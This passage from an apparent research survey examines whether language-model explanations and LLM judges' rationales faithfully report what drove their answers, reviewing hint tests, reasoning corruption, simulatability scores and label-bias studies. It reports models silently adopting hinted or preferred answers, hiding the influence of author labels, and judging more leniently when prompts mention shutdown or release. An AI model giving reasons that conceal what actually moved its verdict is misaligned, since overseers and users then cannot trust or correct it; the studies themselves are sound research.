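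Another solution is to improve the test by removing several possible causes together, or by starting with a text that has neither error and adding one. Mueller recommends doing both, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten possible causes have 1,023 combinations. He also notes that causes in neural networks often add up instead of replacing one another, so removing one usually has some measurable effect.

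If removing the cited cause does not change the model's output, the explanation may be unfaithful, or another cause may have been enough to produce the same output. Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness therefore needs qualifying.

### From agreement to faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers blur plausibility and faithfulness. For marked errors, the argument connecting agreement with faithfulness would go like this:

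1. Experts mark X because it lowers the quality of the text.
2. The model marks X.
3. Therefore, X lowered the model's score.

Experts sometimes mark text for reasons other than a real fault. Annotators in WMT 2025 rejected good Modern Standard Arabic because their instructions required Egyptian Arabic, and people who revise a model's marks sometimes leave its false alarms in place. This matters little for an error like "Spanish" instead of "Italian". If several experts independently mark the same words, they have probably found a real fault, so the first premise is often safe.

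The second premise can fail if the model marks the same words as the experts but for a different reason, as FACET did when it flagged "Bürstenfabrik" as an inconsistency instead of a mistranslation. Researchers can check whether the model and the experts have described the same fault by requiring their categories to match or by reading the reasons the model gives.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the mark and the score are separate outputs. The error may have led the model to mark the word, while the author label led it to lower the score. Donald Davidson made a similar point about people, who can have many reasons for doing something, though only one of them is the reason they did it (*Donald Herbert Davidson*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

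The argument also assumes that whatever the model marks lowers its score. This is true if a program adds up the score from the marks, but this doesn't show why the model made those marks. If the model sets the score itself, someone has to test whether the assumption holds.

Agreement with experts could make it probable, though not certain, that a model's explanations are faithful. A model that marks an error has evidently detected it. If its scores also follow the experts' scores over thousands of texts, the simplest explanation is that the errors it detects usually lower its scores. This is a good argument about the model's general behaviour, but a weaker one about any single verdict. Agreement is also evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations agree with experts more often than unfaithful ones do.

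Suppose half of a judge's explanations are faithful. If 60% of the faithful ones and 30% of the unfaithful ones agree with experts, an explanation that agrees has a two-thirds chance of being faithful. Now suppose the developers train the judge to give the reasons that experts give, and 80% of both kinds then agree. The explanations look better, but one that agrees now has only a one-half chance of being faithful, the same as any other, so agreement is no longer evidence of faithfulness.

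### Faithful or not, or more and less faithful

Researchers have often treated faithfulness as all-or-nothing and looked for a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong about some inputs. If one counterexample is enough to reject a method, every method will be rejected, and researchers can't tell which ones are good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs.

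The argument for a strict standard is that each claim about a cause, such as the claim that the author label lowered the score, is either true or false. An average over many claims can hide the one that matters. For example, a judge that reports every punctuation error but never mentions the label might still get a high mark for faithfulness.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to combine these views. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the system that should correctly answer a set of causal questions. Researchers choose the questions, how much each one counts, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure wrong answers.

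For Judge B, we might ask whether correcting the error would raise the score and whether removing the label would. The rationale implies the right answer to the first question but, if we read it as a full account, the wrong answer to the second. If the two questions have equal weight, it is half right. A translator who wants to know what to fix would count only the first question and find the rationale fully faithful, while a developer checking for bias would count only the second and find it useless. Each answer is right or wrong, but the overall degree of faithfulness depends on how the questions are weighted, so a figure for it means little unless researchers report which questions they used.

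### Whether a short text can report a large computation

A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations to reach a verdict, but its rationale may be 30 words long. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that any such rationale has to be selective. Barez and colleagues agree that an explanation needn't match the internal computation step by step, but they ask for explanations to be more complete.

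*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that gives some idea of how much information can be lost when text describes a model's internal state. One copy of a model turns an activation, the list of numbers that represents the network's state at one layer, into a few English phrases. A second copy tries to recover the numbers from the phrases. For three Claude models, the recovered numbers captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. This result covers only one layer, and the method trains both copies specifically for the task.

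Šekrst and Geld argue that even perfect recovery of an internal state from an English description would not show that the description was true. A text can contain enough information to identify the state while describing it wrongly, much as a shelf number can identify a book without describing its contents.

A short explanation can accurately report an important cause even if it omits nearly everything else the network did. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the explanation "The model first worked out that the state was Texas". The evidence is limited because the researchers found these components in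 a substitute network trained to imitate the model, though the changed answer came from the model itself.

A rationale should not be held to the standard of recording the full computation. If three errors account for almost all of a low score, one sentence can name them. But a score could also come from hundreds of features of the wording that each matter little. A short rationale would then omit most of the causes, and a complete one would be too long for a translator to use.

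## Tests of faithfulness and what they have found

Researchers built most faithfulness tests for multiple-choice questions, because a program can easily tell whether a model has changed its answer. In these tests, they change the question or the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer and explanation respond as they should. The same procedures would work for a judge that picks the better of two translations.

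### Hints in the question

The most common test comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added a suggestion to a question and checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. In one version, which *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reuses, the user writes, "I think the answer is (B) but I'm curious to hear what you think." The models often adopted the suggested answer and gave other reasons for it.

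The usual score counts only the answers that the hint appears to have changed:

$$\text{hint score} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a wrong option. It switches to that option 40 times, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those cases. The score is 30/40, or 75%.

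In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models acknowledge in their reasoning the hints they use to answer questions. Across the six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 exam questions, and text hints made them switch to the hinted wrong answer 10,276 times. Young checked for mentions of the hint in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4 read the chain of thought and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. Second, a program searched for keywords such as "professor", and three other models voted on the cases where it found none.

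| Hint | What the prompt adds | Switched answers | Score, Claude (%) | Score, keywords and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | A data tag contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
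| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

A sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely changed anything. By Claude's count, the overall score was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

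Models mentioned hints that involve breaking rules more often than hints that appeal to an authority or to their own earlier answer. Young suggests that training encourages models to point out ethical problems. Cornish and Rogers found an even larger difference in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones on logic puzzles.

The two methods differ most on the professor's hint, and Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), explains why. In one example, the reasoning mentions the professor's suggestion and then continues, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The keyword search counts this as a mention, but Claude counts it as unfaithful because the reasoning treats the agreement with the professor as a coincidence. Claude's reading fits the experiment better, since the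 model had chosen a different answer without the hint. Still, someone who only wants to know whether the prompt contained a hint could learn that from this text.

The choice also affects which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 by Claude's count and first by the other. Young calls the rankings stable, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in the 2025 study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. A hint score therefore depends on the hint and the method of detecting mentions as well as on the model.

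Mentions were also much rarer in the final answers than in the chains of thought. Keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers, and for GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong because the prompt told the models to select an option and did not ask them to justify it.

Some answers switch by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to treating a single run as proof. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a version of the score that corrects for chance. If one switch in ten happened by chance, a raw score of 60% would become 60/0.9, or 67%, because a model shouldn't be expected to mention a hint that had no effect. Young's formula has no such correction, though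 the models ran at the least random setting.

### Harder hints and hidden preferences

How often a model follows a hint without saying so depends on how much work the hint requires. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints with complex ones, which the model has to decode before it can use them. All 11 models followed simple hints silently more often than they chose the same answers without a hint, although the size of the effect varied about tenfold. With complex hints, silent following was rare in every model except Qwen3.5-122B, where it was 17 percentage points above the baseline. A model that has to decode a hint tends to do so in its chain of thought, where a reader can see it. A label naming the author of a translation requires no decoding, so it is more like a simple hint.

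An AI agent may also pick up a hint from an email or a web page instead of the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle refugees, and the hint indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The hint appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. It is either a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference.

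Their score is stricter than the usual one, because the reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer. Let $F$ be the share of answers that match the preference and $V$ the share of those whose reasoning states this decision. The share that match it silently is

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

If half of the answers match the preference and the reasoning admits it in 60% of them, $U$ is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

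Every model was less likely to admit tailoring its answer when the preference came from a tool, and also when it had to infer the preference. The drop with tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent matches were also more common with tools in every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points.

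Some of the silent matches may be coincidences. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half the time. Across all models, answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but this doesn't show that the cue decided which side the model took once it was added.

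### Shortened and corrupted reasoning

Hint tests look for something missing from the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead tested whether the model used the reasoning it had written. They altered the text in four ways and asked for the answer again:

1. Cut the reasoning off after each sentence.
2. Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
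3. Replace all the reasoning with dots.
4. Have another model reword the beginning, then let the original model continue.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model arrived at 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

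For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model still gave its original answer against where they cut the text or inserted the mistake. They measured the area over the curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed, and larger values mean the answer depended more on the reasoning. The table shows results for four of the eight sets of questions.

| Questions | Area, cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
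|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model needed its reasoning for algebra but hardly needed it for easy science questions. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer without improving accuracy. Dots in place of the reasoning gave no improvement on any task over answering without any reasoning, so the gain from reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the model encoding information in its choice of words.

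On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than a model with 175 billion did. This suggests that the larger model needed the reasoning less, which is a safer interpretation than Lanham and colleagues' description of its reasoning as less faithful.

An unchanged answer shows that the text was not needed, but the text may still be true. For example, a judge may see immediately that a translation has "Spanish" where it should have "Italian". Deleting the judge's explanation would leave the score at 25, even though the explanation is true. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after a decision can be faithful. Some later work ignores this. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) counts part of a chain of thought as unfaithful if replacing it with dots leaves the answer unchanged.

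A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either. Suppose an author label leads a judge to write a harsh critique that never mentions the label, and the judge then bases its score on the critique. Corrupting the critique would change the score, so the judge would pass this test but fail the hint test.

### Is reasoning unfaithful if it omits the hint?

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava argued that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They repeated the hint test on three small models. In every setting, the models' reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. They then applied other tests to the same reasoning.

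Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for larger models. They also trained models to forget individual steps of their reasoning, then asked for the answer again without a chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. This method links the steps to what is stored in the model's parameters, which deleting text from the prompt can't do.

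Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it. Let $c_h$ be the reasoning it wrote when it saw the hint, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. The indirect effect is

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The model sees the question without the hint both times, and only the reasoning changes. If the probability of the hinted answer rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the hint has an indirect effect of 0.30 through reasoning that doesn't mention it. To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint to the question but keep the original reasoning. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect.

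This is good evidence that the reasoning helped to produce the answer. But suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the argument leads it to choose B. A reader would learn why the model chose B, but not why it argued for B. Whether the reasoning is faithful then depends on whether an explanation must include the causes of the reasoning as well as those of the answer.

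Their remaining evidence comes from asking each question 128 times. Of the $n$ responses that switched to the hinted answer, $c$ mention the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ such responses mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten switched responses mention the hint, the chance of seeing at least one mention is 0.20 when sampling one response and 0.78 when sampling five. With the professor's hint and 16 responses, this chance was nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many responses had merely left the hint out.

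However, the measure rises with $k$ whenever some responses mention the hint. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 responses would be enough to reach 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the small models' curves stayed nearly flat for hints in metadata or black squares. But a near-zero chance of mentioning those hints would also produce a flat curve. Users also normally read only one response.

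The model used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the dots and forgetting tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. They see the hint score as a measure of whether a model reports an influence the researchers know about, which a developer looking for bias often needs to know.

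It is also unclear whether models are more likely to mention the hints that influence them most. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) estimated a hint's influence by copying internal activations between runs of a model. The correlation between this estimate and whether the model mentioned the hint was almost exactly zero across all cases, but 0.58 across the nine in which the answer had changed. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the paper leaves the question unresolved.

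### Predicting the model's next answer

A faithful explanation should help a reader foresee what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, readers will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says that they can't, its explanation has misled them about how it decides, although its answers about both birds are correct. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability and measure it as follows:

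1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Other models write related questions.
3. A reader infers from the explanation how the first model would answer them, and skips any question on which the explanation has no bearing.
4. The first model answers the remaining questions.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{answers the reader predicted correctly}}{\text{questions the reader did not skip}}$$

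GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions about facts. Their precision was 92% to 93% on choosing which of two responses people had preferred, a task much like a judge's, though GPT-4 also acted as the reader there. Whether the model explained itself before or after answering made no clear difference. When the researchers made models defend answers the models had rejected, precision on the factual questions dropped from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

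People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01). The raters agreed with one another much more closely (0.39), so noise in their ratings doesn't explain the result. A convincing explanation may not help people predict what the model will do next.

The weakness of this measure is that a reader might have predicted the same answers without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the reader predict once without the explanation and once with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with both people and models as readers.

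Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, then

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues developed this test partly because hint tests reveal less as models improve and hints mislead them less often. Predicting from explanations doesn't require misleading the model. The problem with hint tests is not yet severe for open-weight models, since the hints in Young's experiment still changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model.

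The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models predicted each model's answers to related questions, which came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

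Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2's answer was to let the car continue, and its explanation was a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, its answer was to swerve.

The gains don't all come from information that only the model itself has. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points. The replacement explanations were therefore about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own. The small difference is better evidence for faithfulness than the full gain, because a different model can produce a sensible explanation without information about how the first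 model decided.

Random variation doesn't explain most of the remaining errors. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the explanations reached 35.6%.

The main results cover only yes-or-no decisions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that free text is harder to predict. Given a model's explanation that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that the summary will mention an opening ceremony, but not its exact wording. A judge's score would be easier to predict than its list of marked errors.

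Outsiders can run this test on commercial models, which is useful because developers publish little about faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not systematically include such tests in its safety reports.

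### Decisions with known rules

All these tests have to infer a model's reasons from its behaviour. But when a decision comes from written rules, a program can work out exactly which reasons were correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) used this method to check 141,750 explanations of why a rule system had refused a request, such as an application for student aid or access to a document. The explanations came from 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

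One family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home. If the family had reduced their assets and applied again, they would still have been ineligible because of the home.

The study therefore scores explanations on fidelity and recourse validity. An explanation has fidelity if it gives a reason that the rules applied. It has recourse validity if some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. The explanation of the family's refusal has fidelity but not recourse validity. Average fidelity ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across the models, and recourse validity from 0.23 to 0.99. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, even the strongest group of models achieved recourse validity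 in only 84% of cases on average.

Three judges then rated a sample of explanations from 1 to 5. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. The low ratings mostly did not go to the explanations that were wrong. A judge rated an explanation with fidelity above one without it only 54% to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%.

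The judges did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna distinguished explanations with recourse validity from those without it 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. Evidently, a strong judge checks the rules when asked what would happen after a specific change, but can approve anything that sounds right when asked only whether the explanation is correct.

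The models explained decisions they had not made, usually with the rules in the prompt, so the test can't show whether a model reports the causes of its own verdicts. The models also depended heavily on seeing the rules. Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B's recourse validity fell from 0.97 to 0.58.

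## Whether judges report what moved their verdicts

Researchers have adapted the hint test from question answering to judges, usually by labelling the text instead of suggesting an answer. In the published tests, the labels often changed verdicts and the judges' stated reasons rarely mentioned them, but the tests that checked the reasons for this mostly used models that are now old.

### Labels for authors and dates

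*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges. Both used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations that people wrote on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The judge picks the better text in each pair and gives a brief reason.

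The prompt gives the two texts, followed by an invented label for each, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. A second run swaps only the labels. Other labels in the follow-up describe the source (expert, human, language model or unknown) and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

The verdict shift rate measures how much the labels matter. For dates, the results tables compute it as

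$$\text{verdict shift} = p(\text{first} \mid \text{new, old}) - p(\text{first} \mid \text{old, new})$$

The first term is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text when it is labelled "new", and the second is the share when it is labelled "old". On factual answers, GPT-4o picked the first text 72% of the time when it was labelled "new" and 42% when it was labelled "old", a shift of 30 points. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of the judge's reasons that mention the label. The table shows both rates for dates, in per cent.

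| Judge | Factual answers, shift | Factual answers, acknowledged | Stories, shift | Stories, acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the dates. Qwen3 shifted by 74 points towards stories by "educated" authors and mentioned education in 13% of its reasons. Gender and ethnicity made little difference.

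### Problems with the two rates

*The Judge Who Never Admits* defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables report a net difference, which can be much smaller. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, GPT-4o picked the answer labelled new in both runs for 40 pairs and the answer labelled old in both runs for 10. In the other 50 pairs, it picked the same answer both times, the first in 32 pairs and the second in 18. It would then have picked the first answer 40 + 32 = 72 times in one run and 10 + 32 = 42 times in the other, as in the study. The net difference is 30 points, but 50 verdicts changed. The published figures are consistent with between 30 and 86 changed verdicts.

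A shift near zero doesn't show that a judge ignored a label, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. This could have happened in the study, which concludes that judges were effectively insensitive to gender.

The acknowledgement rate has a different problem, because it also counts the judge's reasons for verdicts that the label didn't change. In the example, a judge that mentioned the date exactly when it mattered would have a rate of only 50%. Qwen3's 57% could mean that it mentioned the date every time the date changed its verdict, or that it mentioned the date only when the date made no difference. Qwen3 also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual answers, where its net shift was only 3 points.

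Rates of zero are easier to interpret, because if none of the reasons mentions the date, none of the reasons for changed verdicts does either. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku are therefore better evidence than the higher rates for Gemma and Qwen3. However, the study doesn't describe its method for detecting mentions, and in Young's hint tests the choice of method made a large difference.

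The prompt also makes judges less likely to mention the label. It asks for the choice first and then for a brief explanation of why the chosen response is better. The reasons therefore come after the verdict and can't have influenced it, though both papers describe the results as evidence about chains of thought. A judge could also take the request literally and describe the merits of the text, since "it was written in 2025" doesn't say what is good about an answer. A developer who reads the reasons to look for bias would still learn nothing about the label.

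### When the reasoning comes first

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges classify 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, reasons before giving its verdict. In some runs, the prompt included a sentence about the verdicts' consequences, such as retraining or permanent shutdown for a model with low scores, or release to millions of users for one with high scores.

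The judges mostly became more lenient. On subtly harmful responses from one benchmark, the reasoning judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to users. A keyword search of that judge's 4,560 chains of thought found no mention of the consequences.

Part of the 9.8-point drop may be chance, because it is the largest of 72 comparisons and this judge ran with some randomness. The other two judges ran without randomness and also became more lenient on the same responses, by 4.0 to 7.3 points. It is more surprising that the keyword search found no mention of the consequences, since keywords appeared in most chains of thought in Young's hint tests. The difference may arise because a hint proposes an answer, which the model can discuss, while a sentence about consequences contains nothing about the response under review. The search could also have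 missed indirect references.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, count mentions more carefully. Their seven models decided on job interviews, loans and university admissions instead of judging texts, but the design would work for judges too:

1. Create two versions of an application that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion.
2. Collect a decision and the reasoning for each version.
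3. Compare the number of decisions that changed in the applicant's favour with the number that changed the other way, using a standard test for paired data (McNemar's test).
4. Check whether the reasoning cites the attribute, but only for decisions that changed. A remark that religion was "not a factor" counts as citing it.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

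As in the hint tests, some decisions change by chance, so even this figure probably exaggerates how often the model fails to mention religion's influence. The reported p-value implies that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 changed by chance, and chance changed as many in the other direction, religion caused only about 90 of the changes. The 12.4% amounts to about 43 decisions, so the model might have cited religion in up to half of the decisions that religion changed.

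Models often did cite the attributes that influenced their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues list the attributes that influenced at least one model but that the model's reasoning cited in no more than 30% of changed decisions. In 83% of the remaining results for those attributes, the model's reasoning cited the attribute in more than 30% of changed decisions.

### Judges from 2026

Labels still affect how current models rate texts. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, the economist Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate four of his own texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the file name in the prompt, for example to "Document_from_Claude", and collected 152 ratings for each combination of judge, text and name.

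A language model's name lowered the average rating by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude, compared with a neutral name or his own. Some effects on single texts were larger. Claude rated an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but a book extract 0.56 points lower, so a developer can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed amount to every score.

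*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges rated sets of 20 story ingredients on 7-point scales, with each set labelled as the work of either the judge itself or another language model. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who chose the ingredients. All ten judges showed the effect, with reasoning set to high where the model allowed it. Labelling a research proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score but lowered its feasibility score, so the label doesn't make judges uniformly more generous.

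Neither study shows whether current judges would mention the label. Popov told the judges to return only a number. Chae and colleagues asked for a short justification with each score, but their results are about the scores, not the justifications.

### Verdicts and rationales under five label conditions

Tapwal and colleagues examined both the verdict and the rationale, in the 2026 study *Faithful or Fabricated?* They call a judge cue-invariant if neither changes when an irrelevant label changes. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries under these conditions:

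1. **Blind:** no labels.
2. **Truth:** labels that say whether a language model or an older summarising program wrote each summary.
3. **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
4. **Placebo:** a credible badge that carries no information.
5. **Reveal-after:** swapped labels first, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

For most experiments, one language model wrote both summaries so that neither would be clearly better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties while the other judged 92 to be. Because the same model wrote both summaries, even the "truth" labels were false for one of them.

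The table shows how often each judge preferred the first summary in 1,000 comparisons, with a simple prompt that asked for a verdict and then an explanation. The prompt allowed ties, but no judge declared one.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
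| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges don't seem to have responded to the content of the labels. With the labels swapped, all five judges still preferred the first summary more often than they did without labels. A preference for summaries labelled as a language model's work should have moved them towards the second. Tapwal and colleagues describe the result of the swap as negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another.

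The reveal-after condition is just as puzzling. Mistral and Zephyr always picked the first summary, under both the true and the swapped labels. Yet when the correct labels replaced the swapped ones partway through, Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr changed 82%. The correction itself seems to have prompted these changes, regardless of the content of the new labels.

For rationales, Tapwal and colleagues looked only at cases where the verdict was the same with and without labels. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the drift between the explanations $x$ and $y$:

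$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

The drift is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The reported averages of about 0.75 to 0.81 would require cosine similarities of about −0.5 to −0.6. Two explanations of the same pair of summaries should be far more alike than that, so these figures are doubtful.

A second measure gives an explanation 1 point if it is more similar to a description of the favoured label than to one of the opposite label, 0 if it is less similar, and half a point if it is equally similar to both. Mistral had the highest average, about 0.43. Because this is below 0.5, its explanations resembled the opposite label more often than the favoured one, although Tapwal and colleagues treat the score as strong alignment with the label.

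### Evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also propose a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the judge collect its evidence before it states a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or refer to a passage that supports it, and the judge may not give a verdict yet.
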